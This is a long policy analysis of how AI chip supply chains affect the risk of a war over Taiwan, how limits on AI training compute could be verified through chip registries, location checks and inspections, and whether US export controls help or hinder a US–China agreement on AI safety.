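In *Globalization mitigates the risk of conflict caused by strategic territory*, Gallea and Rohner (2021) found from a worldwide dataset that strategically important places see more fighting when international trade is less open. The Taiwan Strait is an obvious candidate for such a place. In *The Fragmentation Paradox*, Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025) model two rivals who negotiate to avoid a war. Trade determines what each would give up by fighting, which in turn affects the concessions they make and the chance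 of a settlement. The disputes arise for reasons outside the model, so it fits a conflict over Beijing's claim to Taiwan, but not a war that China starts to disrupt America's chip supply.

### A network of chokepoints

Pham and Scholten think the usual idea of the silicon shield overstates TSMC's role in protecting Taiwan. If TSMC could make advanced chips with Taiwanese inputs alone, they argue, China would have a stronger reason to invade, because it could seize the factories and use them. In their view, TSMC's dependence on foreign suppliers protects Taiwan. TSMC needs ASML's machines, which need light sources from TRUMPF and optics from Zeiss, both German companies. It also needs design software, most of it American, and Japanese chemicals. Pham and Scholten call this network a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers joined their shields.

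The argument depends on whether a conqueror can seize what it lacks. An army that captures an oil field can pump the oil, but occupying Taiwan would not give it the whole chip industry, because the rest of the industry is in half a dozen other countries.

Pham and Scholten conclude that the United States is weakening its own deterrent. Export controls force China to replace foreign machines and software, so it would have less to lose if a war cut them off. They want narrower controls, limited to technology with direct military uses, with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them. They welcome TSMC's plants in Arizona but oppose copying the whole supply chain on American soil. They admit that their argument assumes the risk of war is spread over many years. Someone who expects the danger to come soon and then pass might prefer to preserve the US technological lead.

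That concession matters because they cite assessments that China won't have a working EUV machine before 2030. Until then, the network would last even with the controls in place, so the controls do little to weaken this kind of deterrence in the years when, on Amodei's timetable, a lead in AI would matter most.

The argument explains why China can't gain a working chip industry by force, but it doesn't cover an attack meant only to keep chips from the United States, which wouldn't require working foundries. A fragile network makes that kind of attack more attractive, since damage in one place stops production everywhere.

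The article is based on *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence*, published in the Review of International Political Economy in 2026. Most earlier work used total trade in finished goods, according to IGCC's *How Economic Interdependence Shapes International Security*. This study looks instead at goods that depend on inputs from several countries. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, which involves recording the conditions present in each international crisis and looking for combinations that regularly go with escalation or with peace. A case study of the chip industry illustrates how the mechanism might work between Taipei, Beijing and Washington. The study concludes that international supply chains promote peace on the whole and that reshoring can unintentionally harm it.

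The method can identify combinations of conditions that go with peace, but it can't estimate by how many percentage points a shared supply chain lowers the risk of war, so nobody can use the result to correct the 40 or the 10 in the worked example. Because it examines only crises, it also can't show whether supply chains prevent crises from arising. No past crisis threatened anything quite like today's supply of AI chips.

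### Whether China could use captured foundries

There are strong reasons to doubt that China could run TSMC's factories after seizing them. In August 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force" because an invasion would leave its factories inoperable. A congressional commission warned in 2021 that uncontrolled shutdowns would damage equipment and that repairs could take months or years. McCallion cites an industry report that found at least 50 points in the chip supply chain where one region dominates, most of them in the United States or allied countries.

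Most of this assumes an invasion followed by a lasting embargo. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) describes a way for Beijing to avoid both. In its 2027 scenario, Chinese forces hold live-fire exercises around Taiwan for three months. Shippers stay away, fuel runs low, and TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion, but Beijing lets supplies for the foundries through. Chinese buyers then offer to buy 51 percent of TSMC, and Beijing promises to protect traffic to the island if Taipei accepts.

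In this scenario the foundries would keep working, and TSMC's foreign suppliers would have to choose between serving a Chinese-controlled company and causing a worldwide shortage. Collins and Erickson find it very plausible that some allies, and powerful interests in the United States, would refuse to cut TSMC off. They compare this with Washington's reluctance to act against Russian oil exports in the first year and a half of the war in Ukraine, and consider TSMC several times more important to the world economy than those exports. Beijing could then decide how many chips American companies got, achieving both capture and denial.

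Collins and Erickson consider such a takeover unlikely, and staff could ruin it by working a little less carefully. Collins and Erickson suggest that Taiwan make it harder with a "golden share" that lets the government veto any takeover, and with employee stock options that become void if TSMC falls under Chinese control. Still, the scenario shows that captured foundries are worthless only if other countries keep refusing to supply them. In a Bristol AI Safety Centre report on Taiwan's options, Yadav and Reason expect sanctions after an invasion but doubt that governments could sustain them effectively.

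### Disabling or destroying the foundries

Yadav and Reason argue that a Taiwanese threat to blow up the foundries to keep them from China would be neither credible nor very useful. The threat is hard to believe because Taiwan's leaders would be destroying the core of their own economy, and it would do little to deter Beijing, which has other reasons to want the island. If Taiwan carried it out, China could blame "separatists" for the destruction in its propaganda, and the United States would have one less reason to fight for the island.

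Yadav and Reason don't discuss perhaps the biggest problem with the threat. It works if Beijing wants to capture Taiwan's chip industry, but not if Beijing wants to stop the flow of chips to American AI companies, because Taiwan would stop that flow itself by carrying out the threat.

Sabotage is more believable. Yadav and Reason suggest damaging equipment that is hard to replace, such as photomasks (the plates that carry a chip's pattern). The head of Taiwan's intelligence service seemed to mean something similar when he said that even if China got the golden hen, "it won't be able to lay golden eggs". According to Pham and Scholten, ASML and TSMC have reportedly developed a way to switch off advanced lithography machines remotely. This could be better than explosives, especially if the companies could switch the machines on again after a Chinese withdrawal, because the United States would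 then still have something to fight for.

Another option is to evacuate the engineers, whose knowledge China would need to run the plants. Yadav and Reason think this is unlikely to succeed, because Taiwan would have to identify the irreplaceable ones and get them out during a war. The engineers would also have to be willing to come back if Taiwan survived.

### What Beijing's behaviour suggests

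Xi has ordered the military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note, while American intelligence assessed that China's leaders had no plan to invade that year. Both can be true, because a government can want an option without planning to use it.

The assessment is some evidence that Beijing isn't motivated by a wish to deny chips to the United States, since it should be in a hurry if it believed that its chance to cripple American AI would end around 2030. But a blockade, which the assessment doesn't cover, would cut off those chips at less risk than an invasion. The agencies could also be wrong about Xi's intentions, or he could change his mind.

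It doesn't show that the silicon shield works, either. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick give several other reasons for Beijing's caution: a weak economy, doubts about a military with little combat experience and recent corruption scandals, and perhaps a belief that excitement about AGI is overblown. Some of the dates they list point towards greater risk: a Communist Party congress in late 2027, which may be Xi's last as leader, and presidential elections in both Taiwan and the United States in 2028.

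China's move away from Taiwan's foundries is also ambiguous. Its commerce ministry has reportedly considered banning the use of foreign foundries, and such a ban counts against capture. But a China that had stopped using TSMC entirely would lose nothing if the plants closed. In the worked example, that would reduce China's loss from 10 to 0 and raise the incentive to attack from +10 to +20. The proposal may have nothing to do with war, since the government could simply want customers for Huawei's suppliers.

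McCallion, writing for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours American military restraint, argues that Taiwan's chips give China little reason to invade, because it couldn't run the foundries, and also do little to deter it. If the loss of chips can deter China, he argues, it will wait until it is self-sufficient, and if it is ready to fight the United States, a chip shortage won't stop it. He thinks American efforts to strengthen deterrence could make Beijing feel that time is running out, and recommends easing tensions while other countries build more foundries.

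The argument about deterrence is slightly oversimplified. A government that could bear either a war or a chip shortage might still be deterred by the prospect of both. Even if it only delayed a war until it could make its own chips, that would be a real benefit, because the delay could last into the 2030s and a lot could change by then.

McCallion's paper came out on 5 October 2022, two days before the first big controls and a few weeks before ChatGPT. It answers the fear that China wants TSMC for itself, but hardly considers that China might want America to lose it. The 2023 Council on Foreign Relations article also gives this little attention. It says that chips make using force more damaging for China without making unification less desirable, and that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic damage. That is probably still right,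 so a politician in Taipei could affect the risk of war more than any chip rule. Denying TSMC to America is the mechanism that has grown most since both pieces appeared, but there is no public evidence yet that it guides Chinese planning.

### How to tell the mechanisms apart

Better evidence would come from actions that only one of the mechanisms would explain. If Beijing holds back because it fears losing chips, it should stockpile ordinary Taiwanese chips, not just AI chips, before taking a serious risk. Its military pressure on Taiwan should also grow as Chinese factories replace Taiwanese ones. Copeland's theory instead implies that pressure rises soon after Washington tightens the controls and eases when it relaxes them. Researchers could compare the dates of rule changes with the number of Chinese military flights near Taiwan, though they would have to allow for elections, official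 visits and arms sales.

A government that planned to capture the foundries would need people and parts to run them. It might secretly collect spare parts for machines that only TSMC uses, or plan to avoid damaging the power lines around Hsinchu. Hiring Taiwanese engineers would be weak evidence of such a plan, because Chinese chipmakers already do that for commercial reasons. Attempts to buy into TSMC through intermediaries would be more suspicious.

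If China instead aimed to deny others Taiwan's chips, it would have little reason to protect the foundries, and in a quarantine it might delay cargo planes carrying AI chips while letting most ships pass. It would also watch American packaging plants, since they determine how long Taiwan remains a bottleneck. If China increased pressure on Taiwan just before such a plant opened, that would be a warning sign, particularly if nothing had changed in Taiwan's politics.

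Amkor plans to start packaging chips in Arizona around 2028, which may make it clearer whether the United States would defend Taiwan for its chips. If chips are the main reason for American support, arms sales and presidential promises to Taiwan should weaken as that plant and others take over Taiwan's work. If support stays the same, the United States has other reasons to defend the island, such as its alliance with Japan, and China would be unwise to wait for American interest to fade.

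## Whether limits on compute could be verified

To check a limit on AI training, inspectors would have to find out how many AI chips a country has, where they are and what they are computing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, took the methods from eight sets of proposals and grouped them by which of these problems they would solve. They expect that governments could track new chips and monitor known data centres even under a strict limit. Undeclared data centres are harder to find, and a lower limit means that inspectors have to look for smaller sites. The study covers only technical obstacles. Both researchers work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which favours an AI treaty.

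### Counting new chips

New chips are the easiest to count because they pass through few factories. Inspectors at TSMC's plants could record each chip's serial number and follow it through testing and packaging to a data centre. They could check their count against sales of high-bandwidth memory, since each H200 carries six stacks. If the memory makers delivered 6 million stacks for H200s and TSMC reported 900,000 finished chips, 600,000 stacks would be unaccounted for. Some would have failed during packaging, but that many stacks could also supply 100,000 undeclared chips.

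The serial numbers would go into a registry that tracks each chip until its owner scraps it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of 20 methods and thinks a registry needs only ordinary engineering. Thieves could still take a few chips in transit, but a large diversion would leave a gap in the records. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider a secret factory for advanced AI chips infeasible today.

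Chips made before the registry starts are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (apparently counted as H100-equivalents) have a known owner. They think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Countries joining an agreement would therefore have to declare their existing chips, and inspectors would have to search for any undeclared ones.

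### Finding hidden data centres

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat, so it needs large cooling equipment. The chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have such equipment. In the United States, 3 percent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, an automated search of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

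The table combines these findings with the earlier formula for training time, again at 40 percent utilisation.

| H100-equivalents at one site | Power | Visible to satellites? | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | no | 289 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | probably not | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | usually, unless concealed | 2.9 days | 289 days |
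| 100,000 | 100 MW | yes, and hard to conceal | 7 hours | 29 days |

A cap of 10²⁶ operations would therefore be much easier to police than MIRI's proposed ban at 10²⁴. A developer with 1,000 hidden chips could break MIRI's ban in a month, at a site that satellites would probably miss. Breaking the higher cap would take 10,000 chips most of a year, which gives inspectors time to find them. Enforcing the lower limit would require more than satellites, and MIRI's plan also relies on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers.

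Electricity records can narrow the search for data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night. But aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too, so steady power use alone doesn't identify a data centre. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Inspectors would also need the utility's cooperation to see the records, whereas they can take satellite pictures without anyone's permission.

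Concealment makes verification harder. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide. For sites that nobody is hiding, they put the detection threshold at 10,000 H100-equivalents. That figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

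### Locating a chip by signal delay

Once a chip is in the registry, inspectors can check roughly where it is without visiting it. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the answer comes back after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way:

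200,000 km per second × 0.005 seconds = 1,000 km

Suppose a server in Singapore queries a chip registered in Malaysia and gets an answer within 10 milliseconds. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. It can't be on the Chinese mainland or on Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. Winding cables and slow equipment only add delay, so they can make a chip seem farther away but never closer. A smuggler might build a radio relay, since radio waves travel at about 300,000 kilometres per second, but even then the chip would have to be within 1,500 kilometres.

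The check is less useful near a border. Taiwan is about 160 kilometres from the mainland, so a chip would have to respond to a server on Taiwan's coast within 1.6 milliseconds to show it was on the island.

Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could run such a system for less than $1 million over several years. Its main weakness is the secret key. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that someone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. A computer in Malaysia could then respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline, which would hide its location but give inspectors a reason to visit its address in the registry. The method can tolerate a few unresponsive chips, since some will have broken, but not thousands from one owner.

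Scher and Thiergart's low-tech alternative is to send inspectors to count the chips and install cameras that show whether any are removed. Governments could start immediately if they were willing to let the inspectors in. A remote check reveals less about the site, so it may be easier to accept.

### Nvidia's tracking tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia had privately demonstrated a location check based on signal delay by December 2025, according to Reuters reporting in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The company built location tracking into Fleet Intelligence, an optional monitoring service for data-centre operators. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the service was a poor defence against smuggling because operators could decline to install it.

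On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use the tool if they operate outside the United States. According to Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*, they will use it to show the Bureau of Industry and Security which chips they have and where. The day after the announcement, Jensen Huang answered questions in Congress about chips diverted to China.

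The operator installs a program that collects readings such as power use, temperature and network delay. The chip signs these with a certificate that Nvidia builds in during manufacture, and the program sends them to Nvidia, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), which repeats reporting by The Register. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the service works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but that only the newer two can prove cryptographically that they are genuine and unaltered. The H100 and H200 are Hopper chips, so the check is weaker for the models that smugglers traded in the Texas case.

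Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 processors, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. That is less than 2 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's output for 2026 alone. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start or exactly how an audit will establish a chip's location. It also hasn't disclosed any penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Even if a chip stays at its declared location, a Chinese developer can rent it remotely.

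The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the version that a House committee approved in March 2026 would require the Commerce Department to put location verification in place and manufacturers to report credible signs of diversion. It would also order a study of further safeguards. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Act was part of the Senate's annual defence bill, though the administration had not endorsed it. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to include the Act in the final bill, which Congress still had to pass.

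The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the Act's requirements unworkable in March. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, Bill Foster, one of the Act's House sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately admitted to him that the company could add location tracking to its chips. Ynet also describes a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found network location checks the most effective and economical option but noted that they reveal smuggling only after it has happened and can't switch off a chip. Foster plans a stricter bill for early 2027, under which a chip would not run without a valid licence.

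### Checking what the chips compute

A data centre that trains a medical model looks the same from outside as one that trains a cyberweapon. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a system of training records to tell them apart (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022). It would work as follows:

1. Built-in software on each chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory, along with a *hash*, a short code that identifies the copy without revealing it.
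2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their hashes.
4. The developer has to match each hash to a training record.
5. Both sides retrain part of the model on computers they both trust and check that the result fits the hash.

A developer who had carried out a forbidden training run would have to admit it or fake a record that led to the same numbers. The records would show how much compute a run took, and they could support other rules, such as a ban on training large models to attack software. The inspectors could never keep the model or its data.

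Random sampling is good at detecting large violations. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine *n* chips, the chance that they miss all 1,000 is about 0.999 to the power *n*. They need to examine about 3,000 chips for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was used in the run. If the run used 10,000 chips, examining 300 would be enough. These figures hold only if every chip in the run kept a hash. If only one in ten did, inspectors would have to examine ten times as many.

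The scheme isn't ready to use. Researchers don't yet have a practical way to guarantee that a training record is genuine, and Shavit presents the design as a set of open problems.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) also proposes monitoring the chips from outside. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between servers, and sensors would record the chips' power use. If an operator claimed to be answering customers' questions but its servers kept exchanging updates as they do in training, inspectors would want an explanation. Both governments would vet the taps and sensors beforehand, so neither would have to trust the chips.

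Cloud companies already hold some of the evidence needed to verify limits on compute, because they count each customer's chip-hours for billing (Egan and Heim, 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*). Software can also recognise AI training from a computer's power use and network traffic. Ansari cites an accuracy of 95 percent with cooperative operators, but nobody has systematically tested such software on operators who disguise their work. Even a 5 percent error rate produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. If ten of 1,000 jobs were training runs, the software would wrongly flag about 50 of the others. The software is accurate enough for choosing which jobs to inspect, but not for accusing a government of cheating.

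Another approach is to make large training runs impractical by limiting how fast chips can exchange data. A chip could communicate quickly with a small group of approved neighbours, but at no more than 1 gigabyte per second with any others. It could still run models, but it would be of little use in a large training cluster. New training methods weaken this idea because they need less communication between chips. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, was trained on machines on several continents that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 20 gigabytes, which could be sent at 1 gigabyte per second in 20 seconds. It isn't clear that such methods will work for the best models, which are far larger.

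*Hardware-enabled mechanisms* are functions built into a chip or server that report, limit or prove how it is used. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie that would scatter some 10,000 tiny locks across a chip. Each lock would allow a set amount of computation, then disable part of the chip unless it received a new licence. The locks would need fewer than 40,000 transistors each and together take up about half a percent of an H100. FlexHEG, a later design by Petrie and others, puts a second processor in a sealed case with the AI chip to monitor everything that goes in or out. If someone opens the case, the processor erases its secret keys. A cheaper option is to use the H100's existing counters of operations performed. Ansari considers these the easiest to cheat, because Nvidia designed them to find faults rather than to resist a dishonest owner.

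### How ready the methods are

Ansari published the readiness ratings in April 2026. The table gives the ones that matter most for an agreement.

| Readiness | Counting and location | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | inspections, trade data, power monitoring | inspections, cloud companies' records, recognising training at cooperative sites |
| Needs ordinary engineering | chip registries, signal-delay checks | recognising disguised training, proofs based on chips' existing security features |
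| Needs research and development | location checks that resist tampering | training records, secure operation counters, FlexHEG, off-switches |
| Speculative | none | network limits built into chips, training runs that start only if several governments approve |

The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may be further along in secret. As of April, nobody had manufactured Petrie's locks or the FlexHEG processor, let alone tested them against physical attack. Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May, but it can only report on chips, not limit them.

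On-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, according to an estimate that Ansari cites. If work started now, they would be in place between 2032 and 2034. If Amodei is right that the decisive period in AI will come by 2030, an agreement would have to rely mostly on inspectors, cameras and sensors outside the chips.

That may be enough for data centres the inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if monitoring left any doubt, the operator could switch the chips off and inspectors could confirm that they stayed off. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. This is true of the automated mechanisms, but Ansari also rates inspections as usable now and well suited to a treaty. Inspections mainly require staff and access. Immature technology is therefore a bigger obstacle for governments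 that want an agreement without foreign inspectors than for those willing to admit them.

### Secrets and hidden functions

Inspections could expose models that cost billions of dollars to develop and are easy to copy. Shavit's scheme reduces this risk because inspectors mostly see hashes, but neither government is likely to show its rival what its military computers are doing. They might declare how many chips each military site has and let its power use be metered from outside. But an exempt site with 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in three days, so military exemptions would work only with a fairly high limit.

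Each government might also suspect that the other had hidden something in the chips or the monitoring devices. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to ask whether the H20 had a "backdoor", a secret way in for outsiders. The company's security chief responded with a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*. Fleet Intelligence is consistent with that promise, since it can't disable a chip and anyone can read the code that operators install. But it sends data about customers' chips to an American company. Foster's licensing bill would give Beijing much better grounds for suspicion, because it would require a kind of kill switch.

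Under an agreement, both governments could publish the designs of their monitoring devices and let the other side take apart a random sample. Licences could require approval from several governments, so that Washington couldn't shut down Chinese data centres by itself. Petrie and colleagues have suggested this, but nobody has worked out a detailed design.

Governments could also tamper with the monitoring hardware in their own data centres. Ansari thinks a state laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but couldn't do this to thousands of chips one at a time. A secret change at the factory would be more dangerous because it would affect every chip produced. Tampering therefore doesn't have to be impossible, as long as it leaves traces that inspectors can find.

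### Chips and uses that are hard to cover

American law can require tracking in Nvidia's chips but not in Huawei's. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is almost as large as the million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten can't account for. To cover Huawei's chips, inspectors would need access to SMIC and to China's memory and packaging plants. Sensors outside the chips would help because they can work with any brand. Buyers who don't want tracking might even switch to Huawei if the scheme were purely American.

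Older chips make limits harder to verify in every country. Shavit warned in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find them all. Inspectors could not rule out training runs small enough to fit on these unmonitored chips. Shavit expects old chips to matter less as newer ones outperform them. Their share of the world's compute will shrink, but better algorithms will let them do more. Governments would therefore have to collect old chips in monitored sites or scrap them, rather than wait for them to become obsolete.

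Inference, or running a finished model, is even harder to verify than training because it takes so few chips. Shavit's scheme covers only training, and Egan and Heim also leave out inference. Leaving out inference was more defensible in 2023, when a model's abilities depended mostly on its training. Models now often get better results by working longer on each answer, so a developer can gain capability through inference, which a training cap doesn't count. Modern training also includes having a model generate many answers and rewarding the good ones, which can look much like serving customers.

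Monitoring hardware alone would also be a poor way to verify the waiting period that Amodei proposed. Sensors can show that chips are running a model, but they can't easily show whether the model is writing a customer's software or designing its own successor.

### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Uranium enrichment poses a similar problem, because the same kind of centrifuge can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, the International Atomic Energy Agency has compared countries' declared stocks with what its inspectors find. It also uses cameras, seals, environmental samples and satellite images. A chip registry with regular inspections would copy much of this system. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from few factories.

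Most of the physical differences between chips and nuclear material make nuclear limits easier to verify. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, so border detectors may find them, whereas a smuggled chip looks like any other electronics. A country that diverts plutonium still has to build a bomb with it, which gives others some time to react, but a forbidden AI model can be copied as soon as its training ends.

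Nuclear inspectors also have a known threshold that changes little. The agency plans its inspections around 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount from which a country could make a first bomb. The number of chips needed for a dangerous model keeps falling as algorithms improve. At the fourfold annual rate used earlier, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take 625 in two years, too few for satellites to find.

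The treaty is also a poor guide to how the United States and China might inspect each other, because it lets both keep nuclear weapons and requires inspections only of countries without them. The United States and Russia have inspected each other's missiles, which is a closer precedent, but China has never accepted such inspections of its nuclear forces.

China admits inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also allows any member to demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. No member used this right in the convention's first 25 years. An agreement on compute would need a similar but faster procedure for undeclared data centres. The convention gives the inspected country up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them onto the site. That is enough time to remove 125 servers, which could hold 1,000 chips.

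## Whether chip controls help or hinder an agreement on AI safety

Inspectors can count a country's chips only if its government lets them in, so an agreement on AI safety works only if both governments want it. The American chip controls could make Beijing more willing to negotiate, because a country that expects to lose a race has more reason to end it. Washington could also offer to relax the controls in return. But the controls could convince Beijing that American talk of safety is a pretext for keeping China weak, and lead it to build a chip supply outside any agreement.

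### Leverage and mistrust

People who want both the controls and an agreement compare the controls to weapons in an arms treaty, which governments give up as part of the deal, not before it. If Washington lifted the controls first, China would be better able to race and would have less reason to accept limits. Lifting them now might restore some of the trust they have eroded since 2022, but not all of it.

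alesziegler, in *alesziegler's quick takes*, makes the opposite case on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people who work on AI risk post. If superintelligence may be close, alesziegler argues, both countries should pause, and hostile measures in AI make that harder. China is unlikely to accept a deal that leaves it behind, because its official history blames technological backwardness for the "century of humiliation" that ended in 1949. An agreement would therefore need the same ceiling for both countries. The better the controls work, the bigger the lead that the United States would have to give up to accept such a ceiling.

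An example with invented numbers illustrates how these arguments interact. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 to either country and losing is worth nothing, and that the risk of catastrophe from racing subtracts 3 from the value for each. An agreement with equal limits is worth 5 to each. If the United States would win with probability *w*, racing is worth 10*w* − 3 to it and 10(1 − *w*) − 3 to China.

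China also has to consider that the United States might secretly break the agreement and win, which would leave China with −3. If China thinks that the Americans would keep their word with probability *p*, the agreement is worth 5*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 3, to China. It prefers this to racing if

*p* > 10(1 − *w*) / 8

| American chance of winning (*w*) | Value of racing to the United States | Value of racing to China | Trust China needs (*p*) | Does the United States prefer equal limits? |
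|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 63% | yes |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0 | 38% | yes |
| 0.9 | 6 | −2 | 13% | no |

The last column assumes that Washington is sure China would comply. Controls that raise the American chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7 reduce the trust China needs in order to sign by 25 percentage points. China still signs if the controls lower its actual trust from 70 to 50 percent, but if they lower it to 30 percent, they prevent an agreement that was possible before.

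At 0.9, the United States is the obstacle because it expects more from racing than from equal limits. Both countries would still gain from an unequal agreement worth 7 to the United States and 3 to China. But if alesziegler is right about Chinese history and pride, China would reject that agreement even though racing is worse for it.

Erich Grunewald, who has studied chip smuggling, replied to alesziegler in a personal capacity. He isn't sure whether easing the controls would help if the only aim were a joint pause. He values the controls mainly in case there is no agreement. They would then give the United States some slack that it might use for safety, and he expects American superintelligence to be safer and to have better values. He thinks that having no agreement is much more likely than having one, and that easing the controls unilaterally would hardly change the odds of one.

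Supporters and critics of chip controls disagree about how likely an agreement on AI safety is and how much the controls change that likelihood. Suppose an agreement is worth 100 units, and the controls are worth 10 without an agreement and nothing with one. If the chance of an agreement without controls is 20 percent, the controls are worth having unless they reduce it by more than about nine percentage points. If the chance is only 5 percent, they are worth having even if they reduce it to zero.

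They also disagree about the order of steps. alesziegler would first offer China an international framework, impose controls only if it refused, and say openly that the refusal was the reason. Grunewald answers that a president might be able to follow that order, but anyone else has to allow for a government that pursues several plans at once. Grunewald is right about how governments work, but alesziegler has found a weakness in the leverage argument. Pressure gives a country a reason to change its behaviour only if the change would end the pressure. Washington's official reason for the controls is China's military modernisation, so on those terms nothing Beijing did about AI safety would get them lifted.

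Chinese-made chips are a smaller obstacle to an agreement than the mistrust argument implies, because if China joined, inspectors could visit SMIC as well as TSMC. Smuggled chips, perhaps a third of China's compute, may be a bigger problem, since their owners have good reason to hide them. An agreement that began with both countries declaring their chips would probably have to protect these owners from American prosecution.

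alesziegler also thinks the controls make war more likely. The United States has usually kept embargoes on widely used goods for countries that it treats as outlaws, such as Russia. A China that faces one in peacetime has less to lose by invading a neighbour. The effect is probably small, because an invasion could still cost China its access to Western banks and markets.

### What the talks have produced

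Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Fudan University in Shanghai. The United States had tightened its chip controls a month earlier.

US and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the two governments' accounts of the meeting. Both called it constructive, but they issued no joint statement and agreed on no project. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected strongly to the controls on AI chips.

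The objection fits the mistrust argument, but it may also reflect who attended the talks. The foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side and treated the talks partly as a way to steady overall relations, so it would probably have raised chips anyway. Washington sent technical experts led by two officials, including Tarun Chhabra, who now works at Anthropic and argues for the controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame this mismatch for the talks' drift into politics and trade.

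In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US chip controls had been in force for two years and didn't prevent this. But the statement required no concession from either side. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each government thought the policy wise whatever the other did, and that the two governments negotiated only over when and how to announce it. At the same meeting, Xi named Taiwan and China's right to development among four "red lines", but he didn't make the nuclear statement depend on them. Within three weeks, both governments had imposed new export controls on each other.

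Trump showed little interest in the AI talks after he returned to office, but his government bargained with export controls. In the truce of October 2025, Washington paused an expansion of its list of restricted companies in return for Chinese concessions on rare earths. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025) reports that Xi proposed AI as an area for cooperation, and that the US trade representative said the leaders hadn't specifically discussed Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The truce is the best evidence that chip controls can work as leverage, but Washington used them to secure minerals and got nothing for AI safety.

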